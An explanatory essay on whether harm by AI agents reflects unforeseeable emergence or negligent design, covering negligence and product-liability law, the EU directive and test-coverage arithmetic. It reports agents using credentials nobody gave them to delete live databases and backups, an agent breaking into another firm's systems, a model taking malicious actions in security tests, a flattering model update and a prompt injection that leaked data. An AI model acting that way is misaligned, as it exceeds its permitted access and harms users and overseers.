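# Unforeseeable Emergence or Negligent Design: Evidence for Judging AI Agent Incidents

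## Two explanations for harm done by an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model with access to tools, which let it carry out a task through a series of actions that people need not approve one by one. Companies use agents to write software, manage files and run parts of their business, and some agents have done real damage by deleting databases or getting into systems that belonged to others. People usually offer two competing explanations for such incidents. The first is unforeseeable emergence, in which the harmful behaviour arose from the interaction of the model, its tools and its surroundings, and no reasonable inquiry beforehand would have revealed the risk. The second is negligent design, in which somebody's choices about access, safeguards, testing or monitoring fell short of reasonable care against a foreseeable kind of harm. A kind of harm is foreseeable if a reasonably careful party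 in the same position would have expected it with the knowledge available at the time.

In a hypothetical case, a company that sells concert tickets buys a coding agent from a software firm and tells it to delete old records from the test system. The agent's login fails, so it searches the company's folders, finds a key that a programmer left in a forgotten script, and uses it to send the delete command. The key also opens the live system, and four years of customer orders are deleted. The software firm says nobody could have predicted this, because its agent had done thousands of similar jobs without ever searching for a key. The ticket company says the firm was careless to sell an agent that deletes data without asking. The hosting company, whose service carried out the command without a second check, makes no statement.

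Neither statement is worth much until an investigator knows which part of the agent did what, and who had set it up that way.

### The parts of an agent, and who chooses them

An agent runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, the surrounding software passes it to a tool, the tool returns a result, and the model proposes the next action until the task is done or a person steps in. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026). The environment is where the agent runs, including the files and systems it can access there. Anthropic uses "harness" for the model's instructions and guardrails, while *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) uses it for all the software between the model's output and the outside world. The wider meaning is more useful after an incident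 because the software that passes a command along is also a place where a check could have stopped it.

Four parties make the choices. The developer makes the model or the agent, the deployer puts it into use, the tool provider runs a service it acts on, and the user gives it the task. One company can fill several of these roles. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI both develops and deploys. If OpenAI builds a customer service chatbot for an insurer, the insurer is the deployer. The ticket company is both deployer and user.

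| Part | What it does | Who makes the choices | In the ticket case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Proposes each action | The model's developer trains it; the agent's developer or the deployer selects it | Proposed a search for another key |
| Harness | Gives the model instructions, passes its actions to tools, returns the results | The agent's developer, and the deployer through settings | Passed on the delete command without asking anyone |
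| Tools | Act on files, databases and outside services | The tool provider builds them; the deployer connects them | Deleted the data at once |
| Permissions | Determine what the agent can reach and change | The deployer and user grant access; the tool provider decides how narrow a key can be | An old key opened the live system |
| Guardrails | Keep the agent within limits | Any of the four parties | Nothing stood between the key and the live data |

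An agent's effective permissions are everything it could do with the access and credentials within its reach, whether or not anyone intended it. The ticket company meant its agent to touch only the test system, but its effective permissions included the live one from the day it could read that script. Guardrails can be instructions, which work only if the model follows them, or enforced limits, which work even if it doesn't. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze". Fortune (2025) reported the deletion from posts by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who was trying out the agent. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Whatever the freeze consisted of, it did not block the agent's commands.

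The parts also affect each other. Liu cites an early demonstration in which GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, reached 48.1% on a set of programming problems by itself and 95.1% inside a loop that let it revise its work. If the surrounding software can change success that much, it can presumably change misbehaviour too. A developer's claim that the model never did this in testing is therefore a weak answer unless the tests used a harness and tools similar to the customer's.

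### What "emergent" can mean

The software firm may well call its agent's behaviour emergent. The word has several meanings, and they call for quite different evidence.

Investigators can set aside the strictest sense of "emergent", in which a property of a whole does not follow from its parts even in principle. The philosopher C. D. Broad wrote in 1925 that no one could deduce such a property "even in theory" from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other combinations (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*). Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls this strong emergence and accepts exactly one clear case of it, consciousness. An AI agent's deletion of a database is unlikely to be another, because the model computes each output from its numerical weights, its input text and usually some random draws. Anyone who had all of these,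 along with the tools' replies, could in principle compute the output again. No log or test could establish that the behaviour was strongly emergent, since failing to derive it would not prove that it can't be derived.

Chalmers calls a phenomenon weakly emergent when it is unexpected given the underlying rules, even if it follows from them. The standard example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, in which moving patterns appear that few people would guess from reading the rules. Chalmers adds that this kind of emergence is partly a fact about the observer. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object that surprise alone is not enough, and would keep the term for systems whose internal organisation has changed so that a new, simpler description predicts them. That may be right as science, but judging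 a company depends on whether the behaviour was surprising, and to whom.

An investigator can check a claim that nobody had predicted the behaviour against published research, earlier incident reports and the warnings that developers issue with their products. To check a claim that this company had not predicted it, the investigator needs the company's own test results, support tickets and internal messages. The software firm's engineers might be genuinely surprised by something that a security researcher described two months earlier, and the investigator would then have to ask whether they should have read it. Conversely, a lack of public warnings proves little about what a developer knew, since it may hold test results that no outsider has seen.

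The philosopher Mark Bedau counts a state of a system as weakly emergent if nobody can derive it from the starting point and the rules except by simulation, as *Strengthening Weak Emergence* explains. An agent's behaviour often seems to fit this definition, because engineers find out what it will do by running it. But engineers who could not have worked out a behaviour in advance might still have seen it if they had tested for it, so weak emergence does not rule out a charge of inadequate testing.

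*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for the defence. Agents combine tools, data sources and other agents while they run, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during development or testing. Even when every component performs as expected, the fault can lie in how they interact. Something similar seems to have happened in training when OpenAI released an update in April 2025 that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes the company's explanation that changes which "had looked beneficial individually" may have caused the problem in combination. The argument is good but limited. The software firm had no way to test its agent against a forgotten script in a customer's folder, but it could have expected that some customer would leave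 a key unsecured. Whether the harm was foreseeable therefore depends heavily on how broadly it is described, which is partly a legal question.

Machine-learning researchers also disagreed about the word in 2022 and 2023. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, applied it to abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and that therefore can't be predicted by simply extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of three-digit addition, where a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that such jumps come mainly from the scoring. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, and an answer of *L* digits counts only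 when all of them are right, the score is roughly *p* to the power *L*. For five digits, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95 takes the score from 3% to 33% to 77%, while the average number of wrong digits falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25. Over 92% of the claimed cases in one large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that some abilities do appear only once a model's training error drops below a threshold, regardless of the metric. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness as contested.

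The debate over emergence is about what appears as models grow, so settling it wouldn't show whether anyone was to blame for what one finished model did in one setting. It does give a reason to distrust test records that contain only passes and failures, because they leave out near misses.

### Both explanations, or neither

An agent's behaviour can be new even when the missing limit that let it do damage was an obvious fault. The deletion at PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental businesses, is a real case much like the invented one. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, gave a coding agent a routine task in a staging environment, a test area separate from the live system. When a credential did not match, the agent found an access token in an unrelated file instead of stopping to ask, according to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026). A single call to the cloud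 provider, Railway, then deleted the live database, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that Railway allowed the same call to wipe the backups. The search for a token may have been new behaviour, but letting one call delete both a database and its backups is an old kind of fault, and it would have done the same damage if an engineer had typed the command.

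Accounts of the deletion differ in how far back they trace its cause. The summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which an AI system wrote, attributes it to the agent's misinterpreting a routine task. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* quotes a post in which Crane wrote, "This isn't a story about one bad agent or one bad API", and blamed an industry that connects agents to live systems faster than it builds the safeguards. Crane has an obvious interest in spreading the blame, since PocketOS had left the token where the agent could find it. But Crane's explanation is closer than the summary's to how Ezell and colleagues analyse incidents. They treat an agent's misreading as the last in a chain of causes, and trace it back to how people built the system and to the tools and information it had at the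 time.

Some people answer that AI agents are inherently unpredictable. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that view alongside the case of a user named Grigorev, who admitted to having "over-relied on the AI agent" to run commands that manage cloud infrastructure. Grigorev responded by adding backups, daily restore tests and protection against deletion, but changed nothing about the agent. Unpredictability is an awkward defence because a company that knows its agent may behave unexpectedly cannot claim to be surprised, at least in general terms, and has more reason to enforce limits on it.

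Sometimes neither explanation fits. The cause may be an attack. Ezell and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions make the assistant reveal private data. The cause may also be misuse by a user who intends harm that the developer does not want. Or it may be an ordinary human mistake, though that label also needs checking. After a run of outages in early 2026, Amazon said that only one incident involved AI and that the cause was an engineering team's "user error". It also said its systems had allowed the error to have too broad an impact, so even by its own account a limit was missing. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents had first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in the trend, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting.

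Harm from a known risk that somebody reasonably accepted is the hardest to classify, because it was foreseeable and yet nobody was negligent. Anthropic points out that an agent which stops at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful, and that users start to ignore repeated requests for approval. Hoffmann describes a similar trade-off in preventing misuse, where a guardrail strict enough to stop a model writing phishing emails will probably stop it writing other emails too. So letting an agent delete records in a test system without asking may be sensible, provided the test system really is separate and somebody has kept a copy of the records. The difference between such a decision and carelessness is usually whether anyone weighed the risk at the time, and what they arranged in case something went wrong.

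More than one of these causes can contribute to the same incident. An attack, for instance, may succeed only because a deployer gave the agent far more access than its job required. Hoffmann drew six mechanisms of harm from more than 200 reported incidents, checked them against a random 200, and found that several can operate at once. Hoffmann also found that cases range from the truly unforeseeable through negligence to reckless disregard, but concedes that placing a case on that range with certainty would require knowledge of the companies' internal decisions, which outsiders generally lack.

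### The investigator's questions

It is safer to set the standard for judging an incident before looking at the facts. Someone who starts from the damage and works backwards will nearly always find a limit that would have prevented it, and hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable after learning that it happened, will make the omission look worse than it was. Saving the logs is the only step that can't wait, because companies delete them on a schedule.

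1. What did each party have to foresee? The software firm is in a much stronger position if the answer is "an agent that searches old scripts for keys" than if it is "loss of live data".
2. What could testing have shown? Nobody can try every combination of task, tool and folder, so the issue is whether some affordable test would have turned up this behaviour or one close to it.
3. What happened, step by step, and how complete is the record? The model's written reasoning helps, but Ezell and colleagues warn that it does not always match the process that produced the action.
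4. What did the agent's effective permissions allow, and who could have narrowed them?
5. What did each party know beforehand, and what would reasonable inquiry have told it?
6. How likely was the behaviour? An agent that goes looking for keys in one run out of five is a different product from one that does so once in fifty thousand.
7. Who bears the doubt? If the logs are gone or the experts disagree, somebody still has to lose the argument, and it may matter whose job it was to keep the logs.

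## What had to be foreseeable, and to whom

Both companies in the ticket case can be right about what was predictable, because each describes the accident in the way that suits it. The software firm describes the exact steps that led the agent to the live data, which hardly anyone would have predicted. The ticket company describes the result, and many people would have predicted that an agent able to delete data might some day delete the wrong data.

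Judges had to decide what was foreseeable, and to whom, long before software existed. Most of the rules come from negligence law in England, the United States and other common-law countries, where judges developed it case by case. A person suing for negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused harm of a foreseeable kind.

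### The kind of harm and the way it happened

In 1951 the crew of the ship *Wagon Mound* spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, and about two days later it caught fire and burned the wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. The Privy Council in London, which then heard final appeals from Australia, decided in 1961 that the operators did not have to pay for the fire. The operators should have foreseen that oil would foul the wharf, but the judges treated fire as a different kind of damage.

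The House of Lords found for the injured person two years later in *Hughes v Lord Advocate*. Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys were playing with one of the lamps when it fell into the hole. The vapour exploded, and the younger boy was severely burned. The judges held that it was enough that a child could foreseeably be burned by a lamp, even though nobody could have expected an explosion. American courts follow much the same rule. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, being unable to foresee how the harm would occur does not normally relieve a careless defendant of liability. So the software firm gains little by arguing that it was odd for an agent to look in that script.

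In 1966 the Privy Council heard a second case about the *Wagon Mound* fire and reached the opposite result. The owners of two ships damaged in the fire brought better evidence of what a ship's engineer would have known, and they won. The wharf's owners had good reason not to press that point in the first case. If the engineer should have known that the oil could burn, their own manager, who let the welding continue, probably should have known it too, and under the law of the time any fault on their side would have lost them the case. Companies in a dispute over an agent face the same problem. If the ticket company argues that everybody knew agents look for keys, it has to explain why it left one where the agent could find it.

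### Choosing the level of description

There is no general rule for how broad a "kind" of harm is. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a worker let a cement cover slip into a bath of extremely hot liquid. The cover reacted chemically, and a minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a man standing nearby. A splash was foreseeable and would have burned him in much the same way, yet the English Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident. That is hard to reconcile with *Hughes*. Judges who describe harm narrowly enough can excuse nearly any defendant, while a description as broad as "software may cause losses" makes every accident foreseeable, so the requirement no longer protects anybody.

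A workable test is to describe the harm at the level of detail someone would have used to choose a precaution against it. The reasoning in *Jolley v Sutton* (2000) is close to this. A London council had left a rotten boat beside a block of flats. Two teenagers jacked it up to repair it, and it fell on one of them and paralysed him. The council admitted that it should have removed the boat, but only because a child might fall through the planks. The House of Lords still held it liable. One judge pointed out that protecting children from the wider risk of meddling with the boat would have cost the council nothing extra, since it only had to remove the boat, which it admitted it should have done anyway.

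For the ticket case, the test gives the following results.

| Description of the harm | Precaution someone would choose against it | Who could take it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent causes a loss | None in particular, short of not using agents | Nobody in particular |
| A mistaken command destroys live data for good | A backup that the same key cannot delete; a delay before deletion becomes final | Ticket company, hosting company |
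| The agent uses a key that nobody gave it | A forced stop when a login fails; keys that open only one system; a search for stray keys | Software firm, hosting company, ticket company |
| The agent reads this script after this failed login and sends this command | Removing this one script | Nobody would have known to |

Only the two middle rows describe something that a person could have acted on, and they can lead to different answers about the same company. For example, the hosting company had good reason to expect mistaken deletion requests, whether from people or software, but perhaps little reason to think about how agents find keys.

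The test also limits claimants. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, defendants are liable only for harm that results from the risks that made their conduct careless. In its best-known illustration, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter is not liable for the toe, because handing her the gun was careless only in that she might shoot someone. Likewise, if the ticket company carelessly kept no backups and its agent emailed the customer list to a stranger, the missing backups would not make the company liable for the disclosure, because the risk they created was of losing data.

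The test is vulnerable to hindsight bias, so an investigator should look for evidence that careful people were already using or recommending the precaution to prevent this kind of harm. That evidence can come from industry guides, the product's manual and the practice of similar companies. A backup that can't be accessed with the live system's key passes easily, because engineers kept such backups long before there were agents. A rule requiring a person to approve every file the agent reads would probably fail, and it would make the agent nearly useless.

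### What a precaution is worth

A foreseeable harm does not oblige anyone to prevent it at any price. The usual way of weighing the price comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who decided *United States v. Carroll Towing* in 1947. A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard and had sunk with its cargo. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the size *L* of the loss if it did, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is negligent when

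*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the ticket company has a 1% chance each year of losing data worth $5 million, and that a separate backup would cost $20,000 a year. The expected loss is $50,000 a year, which is more than the backup would cost, so going without the backup is negligent.

This assumes that the backup removes the whole risk. A safeguard that only cuts the chance from 1% to 0.7% is worth $15,000, and the company could reasonably refuse to pay $20,000 for it. The burden also includes any usefulness the agent loses. If a safeguard costs $20,000 to install and another $35,000 in working time while the agent waits for approvals, the $55,000 total exceeds the expected loss. A developer who says that constant approvals would ruin the product may therefore have a good defence for not requiring them, but none for leaving out a cheap backup.

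The formula also shows why the level of description matters. Suppose an agent could destroy the live data in 200 different ways, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance, which together make up the 1%. A block against one of them, such as reading keys out of old scripts, is worth only $250, so omitting it is not negligent if it costs $20,000. A backup protects against all 200 and is worth up to $50,000. The software firm's point that its agent's behaviour was a rare fluke is a sound reason for omitting the block, but it is irrelevant to the backup.

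In practice, *P* is the least reliable number. Hand conceded two years later that judges can seldom put figures on these quantities. But an investigator often needs to know only whether the probability is above or below a threshold. At these prices, the backup is worth buying if the chance of losing the data is above 0.4%, so it doesn't matter whether that chance is 1% or 3%. A precaution that costs nothing is justified even when the probability of harm is very low. That is largely why the *Wagon Mound*'s operators lost the second time, since nobody gained anything from letting the oil escape. The relevant probability is the one a careful person would have estimated beforehand. The accident itself is poor evidence of it, because even a 1-in-50,000 event happens to somebody if enough people run agents.

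### Defective designs and undiscoverable defects

Unlike negligence, product liability concerns the product sold rather than someone's conduct, although in the United States the two are similar when the complaint is about design. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and if leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The claimant therefore has to identify such an alternative, not just call the agent dangerous. Against the software firm, the alternative might be the same agent with a forced stop after a failed login, and the parties would argue over how much risk the stop removes and how many ordinary jobs it interrupts.

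Two things limit this route for incidents like the ticket company's. American courts have not settled whether software is a product, though in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product claim over defects in the Character.AI chatbot app go ahead. They also often limit a business that has lost only money or records to claims under its contract with the seller, where the price of the service and a cap on damages may matter more than what anyone could have foreseen.

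The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and it makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable without proof of carelessness. Foreseeability still matters because courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its "reasonably foreseeable use" and the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it. An agent is of little use without other software, so its maker can hardly claim that every interaction with a customer's tools was unforeseeable.

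The ticket company, however, would recover nothing under the directive, because only natural persons can claim and data used for professional purposes is excluded. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) similarly states that companies selling an agent under their own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. A family whose agent erases the photographs on their home computer is a better example of a claimant.

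The agent's maker would then have one defence that closely resembles unforeseeable emergence, known as the development-risk defence. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In 1997, ruling on the same defence in an older directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that this standard means the most advanced knowledge available, whatever the manufacturer or its industry actually knew, provided that the manufacturer could have had access to it. The court's adviser in the case gave the example of research published in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, which a European manufacturer could not be expected to find. A paper about AI agents that anyone can download in English is much more accessible.

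An English judgment from 2001, *A v National Blood Authority*, is even less favourable to developers. The suppliers of donated blood knew that some of it carried hepatitis C but had no test to tell which bags did. The judge held that the defence does not cover a known risk, even when nobody can detect it in the individual item. This reasoning applies fairly directly to agents. A developer that knows its agent sometimes uses keys it was never given already knows of the defect, even if it can't predict which run will go wrong. Other courts may read the defence more generously, and none has yet applied the new directive's wording to an agent.

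The directive also counts knowledge that emerges while the product is still within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates. Most agents get updates constantly, so their developers keep control after release. A behaviour that nobody could have discovered at release in January may be common knowledge by June. If the developer leaves the agent unchanged, it will have trouble relying on what it knew in January.

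Whether the defence exists depends on the country. Member states may keep existing laws that deny it. They may also pass new laws denying it, but only for specific categories of product and for reasons of public interest, so a state could in principle remove the defence for AI agents alone. The law firm Covington (2025), in a survey updated in August 2026, lists nine states that have chosen to keep the defence, some with exceptions for particular sectors: Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden. Several of the nine had only published bills by then. Finland's draft leaves the defence out, as Finnish law already did.

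Germany's version, in the Bundesregierung's February bill *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), excludes liability for a defect that nobody could have recognised. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product, the bill judges whether the defect was recognisable at the moment that control ended. The German parliament passed the law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). In Austria, the government had not yet put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline, as Januschewsky found in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). An investigator therefore has to check the law of the country concerned before paying for an expert report on the state of knowledge.

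Each country's general law still governs claims by businesses that lose data and claims that allege carelessness rather than a defective product. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gap with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to one system. Lawmakers are divided over reviving such rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

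### What each party owed

What a party should have foreseen depends on what it could see and what it could change. The agent's developer sees how the agent behaves in its own tests and, usually, across many customers, so it is the party most likely to know that the agent responds to a failed login by looking for another key. It cannot see the ticket company's folders. Its duties are therefore to test for this kind of behavior, build limits into the harness, choose safe default settings and warn customers about the remaining risks. Under the American product rules, a warning is no substitute for a reasonably safe design, so a line in the manual about stray keys would not excuse leaving out an inexpensive safeguard.

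Often one company makes the model and another builds the agent around it. The European directive treats the model as a component, and the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product. The component's maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the product's design or the product maker's instructions. A model developer could use this defence if the agent company had removed every request for approval.

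The deployer knows where the live data is, which credentials give access to it and whether a backup exists. It decides what the agent can reach, and should read the developer's warnings first. Under the directive, it takes on the responsibility of a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the agent outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. Rebuilding the harness so that a customer-service agent can move money might qualify, but changing a setting that the developer provided probably would not.

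The tool provider has the best argument for having foreseen nothing, because it never sees the task and cannot tell a mistaken command from a deliberate one. But it does know which of its commands are irreversible, and it can protect every customer at once. If the hosting company could add a delay before permanent deletion for $200,000 and had 1,000 customers like the ticket company, the delay would cost $200 per customer. The hosting company might reply that customers want commands to take effect immediately and that human engineers managed for years without a delay. That was perhaps reasonable when only engineers sent the commands. Agents send many more commands, faster, and nobody reads each one first, so a provider that knows agents are using its service should reconsider whether a delay is worth the cost.

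Users usually know only the task. An employee who asks for a tidy test system has little reason to think about keys, and it would be unfair to expect a home user to understand permissions. It is fair to expect more of a user who switched off a guardrail or pasted a master key into the instructions. The directive lets courts reduce the compensation of an injured person who was partly at fault.

Several parties may have been careless, and one party's carelessness does not clear the others. Under the directive, two companies liable for the same damage can each be required to pay all of it, and the one that pays can then try to recover a share from the other. Neither can reduce the family's compensation by blaming a third party, or exclude it by contract. American states have different rules, and in many of them a jury divides the fault by percentages. Companies can still agree among themselves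 who will bear a loss, so an investigator should obtain the contracts early. Sometimes there is no other party to share the blame, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face during internal research in July 2026. OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user.

### Blaming the agent

Several companies can share the blame for an incident, but a tribunal in British Columbia refused to let Air Canada shift blame to its chatbot. The chatbot had wrongly promised a passenger a discount for travel to a funeral, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The California Senate Judiciary Committee describes the case in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), its analysis of a bill to rule out this argument in advance. The committee knew of no defendant who had won with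 the argument.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which became law that October, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from arguing in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted" and gives its effective date as January 1, 2026. In terms of the older law, it stops a company from treating its agent as an outsider whose free choice broke the causal link between the company's conduct and the damage.

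The industry group Technet and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that AB 316 might exclude evidence about causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault, but the final text expressly allows all three. The software firm may not argue in California that the agent did it by itself, but it may still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. This is the unforeseeable emergence argument, so AB 316 affects the dispute less than its summary suggests. The claimant also still has to prove every part of the case. The prohibition may not cover a hosting company that merely received a command from somebody else's agent, because it applies to companies that developed, modified or used the AI, and the hosting company arguably did none of these.

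Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that words like "misaligned" and "rogue" hide human decisions. People set the agents' goals and limits, and people decide whether to stop them after a warning. The paper wants investigators to use the term "AI model hazards" instead, meaning "conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards". It warns that an investigator who starts by asking why the model behaved as it did may end up building the company's defence.

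Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has taken a similar position. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (Bolt, 2026) reports his warning that human operators are accountable, not their tools. Two years earlier, Ferguson had seemed more sympathetic to developers. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan) recalls that he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr because others might misuse its general-purpose writing tool to produce fake reviews. The two positions are compatible, because a fake review needs a dishonest customer, whereas an agent can break into a system without being asked to.

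Nguyen and colleagues are right to start with permissions, warnings and decisions, because an investigator who begins there will find the human choices. "Rogue" is a poor word for a program that used a key it could access. But they go too far in writing that outputs are simply the result of human processes and decisions. That is true of every product, including one with a defect that nobody could have discovered, so it can't show whether anyone was careless. An investigator also has to examine the model's behaviour, because without knowing how often the agent looks for keys and whether it stops when told to, nobody can estimate *P* or tell which safeguard would have worked.

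A more basic objection is that negligence may be the wrong standard for agents altogether. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne writes that if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties, companies and users have to consider whether negligence is adequate. Suppose 1,000 companies each buy every safeguard that is worth its price, and each company's yearly chance of a $5 million accident falls from 1% to 0.2%. About two of them will still have such an accident each year. Under a negligence standard, the victims bear those losses because no company was negligent, and the victims may be strangers who had never heard of the agent.

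Strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness, would move those losses to the companies that profit from agents. The existing American rule for abnormally dangerous activities fits poorly, because it requires a highly significant risk of physical harm and doesn't apply to activities in common use. Courts could instead adapt the rule that employers are liable for their employees' negligence, and ask whether a careful human programmer would have used the key. Most people would probably answer no, and the company would then be liable however well it had tested its agent. But strict liability may hold a developer liable for risks that only the deployer can control, and give the deployer less reason to keep backups.

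The well-known deletions do not yet make a strong case for giving up on negligence. At Replit, a freeze failed to block the agent's commands, and at PocketOS, a single call could destroy both the database and its backups. Neither incident looks like the result of the small risk that remains despite reasonable care. Strict liability would not end disputes about fault either, because the companies would still have to settle who repays whom. Under the German bill, that depends mainly on which company did most to cause the damage.

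## Why testing cannot cover everything, and what it can show

Someone who accuses a company of negligence can usually point to a test it never ran. The company usually answers that nobody can test everything an agent might do. Simple arithmetic shows that this is true, but it excuses much less than developers sometimes suggest.

### How many runs are possible

An agent that can choose among *b* actions at each of *n* steps can follow *bⁿ* different sequences. With 20 actions and 30 steps, which is modest for a coding agent, that is 20³⁰, or about 10³⁹, and doubling the steps to 60 squares that number. A computer trying a billion sequences per second would need over a trillion times the age of the universe to get through the 30-step sequences alone.

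These figures leave out the agent's surroundings. A delete command that is harmless in one folder may be disastrous in another, so testers would have to try every sequence in every possible state of the files, websites and other agents that the agent could encounter. A hundred files that each may or may not contain a working key already have about 10³⁰ possible states.

A product can be trustworthy even if nobody has tested every case. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, but engineers trust it because they can prove from its design that it adds correctly. Nobody can do that for a large language model (LLM), whose behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights rather than written rules. Testers have to infer what it will do in untried cases from what it did in similar ones, and a small difference between cases can greatly change its behaviour. The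 UK AI Security Institute gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model hard cybersecurity tasks in a simulated environment. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A tester who had used only the stricter wording would have found a rate 30 times lower.

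The count also exaggerates the problem, because an agent does not pick its actions at random. It would never produce most of those 10³⁹ sequences, and many of the rest have the same result, a deleted database. The count shows that testing every path is impossible, but it doesn't show how hard a particular fault would have been to find.

### Parts that pass separately and fail together

Testing parts one at a time takes much less work, but it misses faults that appear only in combination. The changes in the April 2025 GPT-4o update had each looked good separately, but the updated model flattered users. One change added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The company began withdrawing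 the update three days after finishing the release.

Ten changes can form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, so a developer that tried to test every combination would soon run out of time. The interaction that caused the flattery was hard to predict, but a test for flattery on OpenAI's finished model would probably have caught the problem, whichever combination was responsible. The company had discussed the risk for a while, and its own published rules for model behaviour discouraged flattery, yet none of its launch tests measured it. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, because its test scores and a trial with a small number of users looked good, and later said this was "the wrong call".

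The ticket company's accident has a similar structure. Separate tests of each part could easily have found no problems. An agent that keeps trying after a failed login is often useful, a key in an old script does nothing until somebody uses it, and a hosting service that deletes data immediately suits engineers who know what they are deleting.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent misbehaves in a fraction *p* of its runs, and that one run has no influence on the next. A single run is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* runs are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is therefore

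1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| How often the agent misbehaves | Chance that 100 tests show it | Chance that 1,000 tests show it | Chance that 10,000 tests show it | Average failures per day at 100,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 1 run in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | 100 |
| 1 run in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% | 10 |
| 1 run in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 1 |

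A thousand tests have about a 90% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs. If customers run the agent 100,000 times a day, they will encounter that behaviour about ten times on the first day. The developer can therefore truthfully report that it never saw the behaviour in testing, even though customers see it daily.

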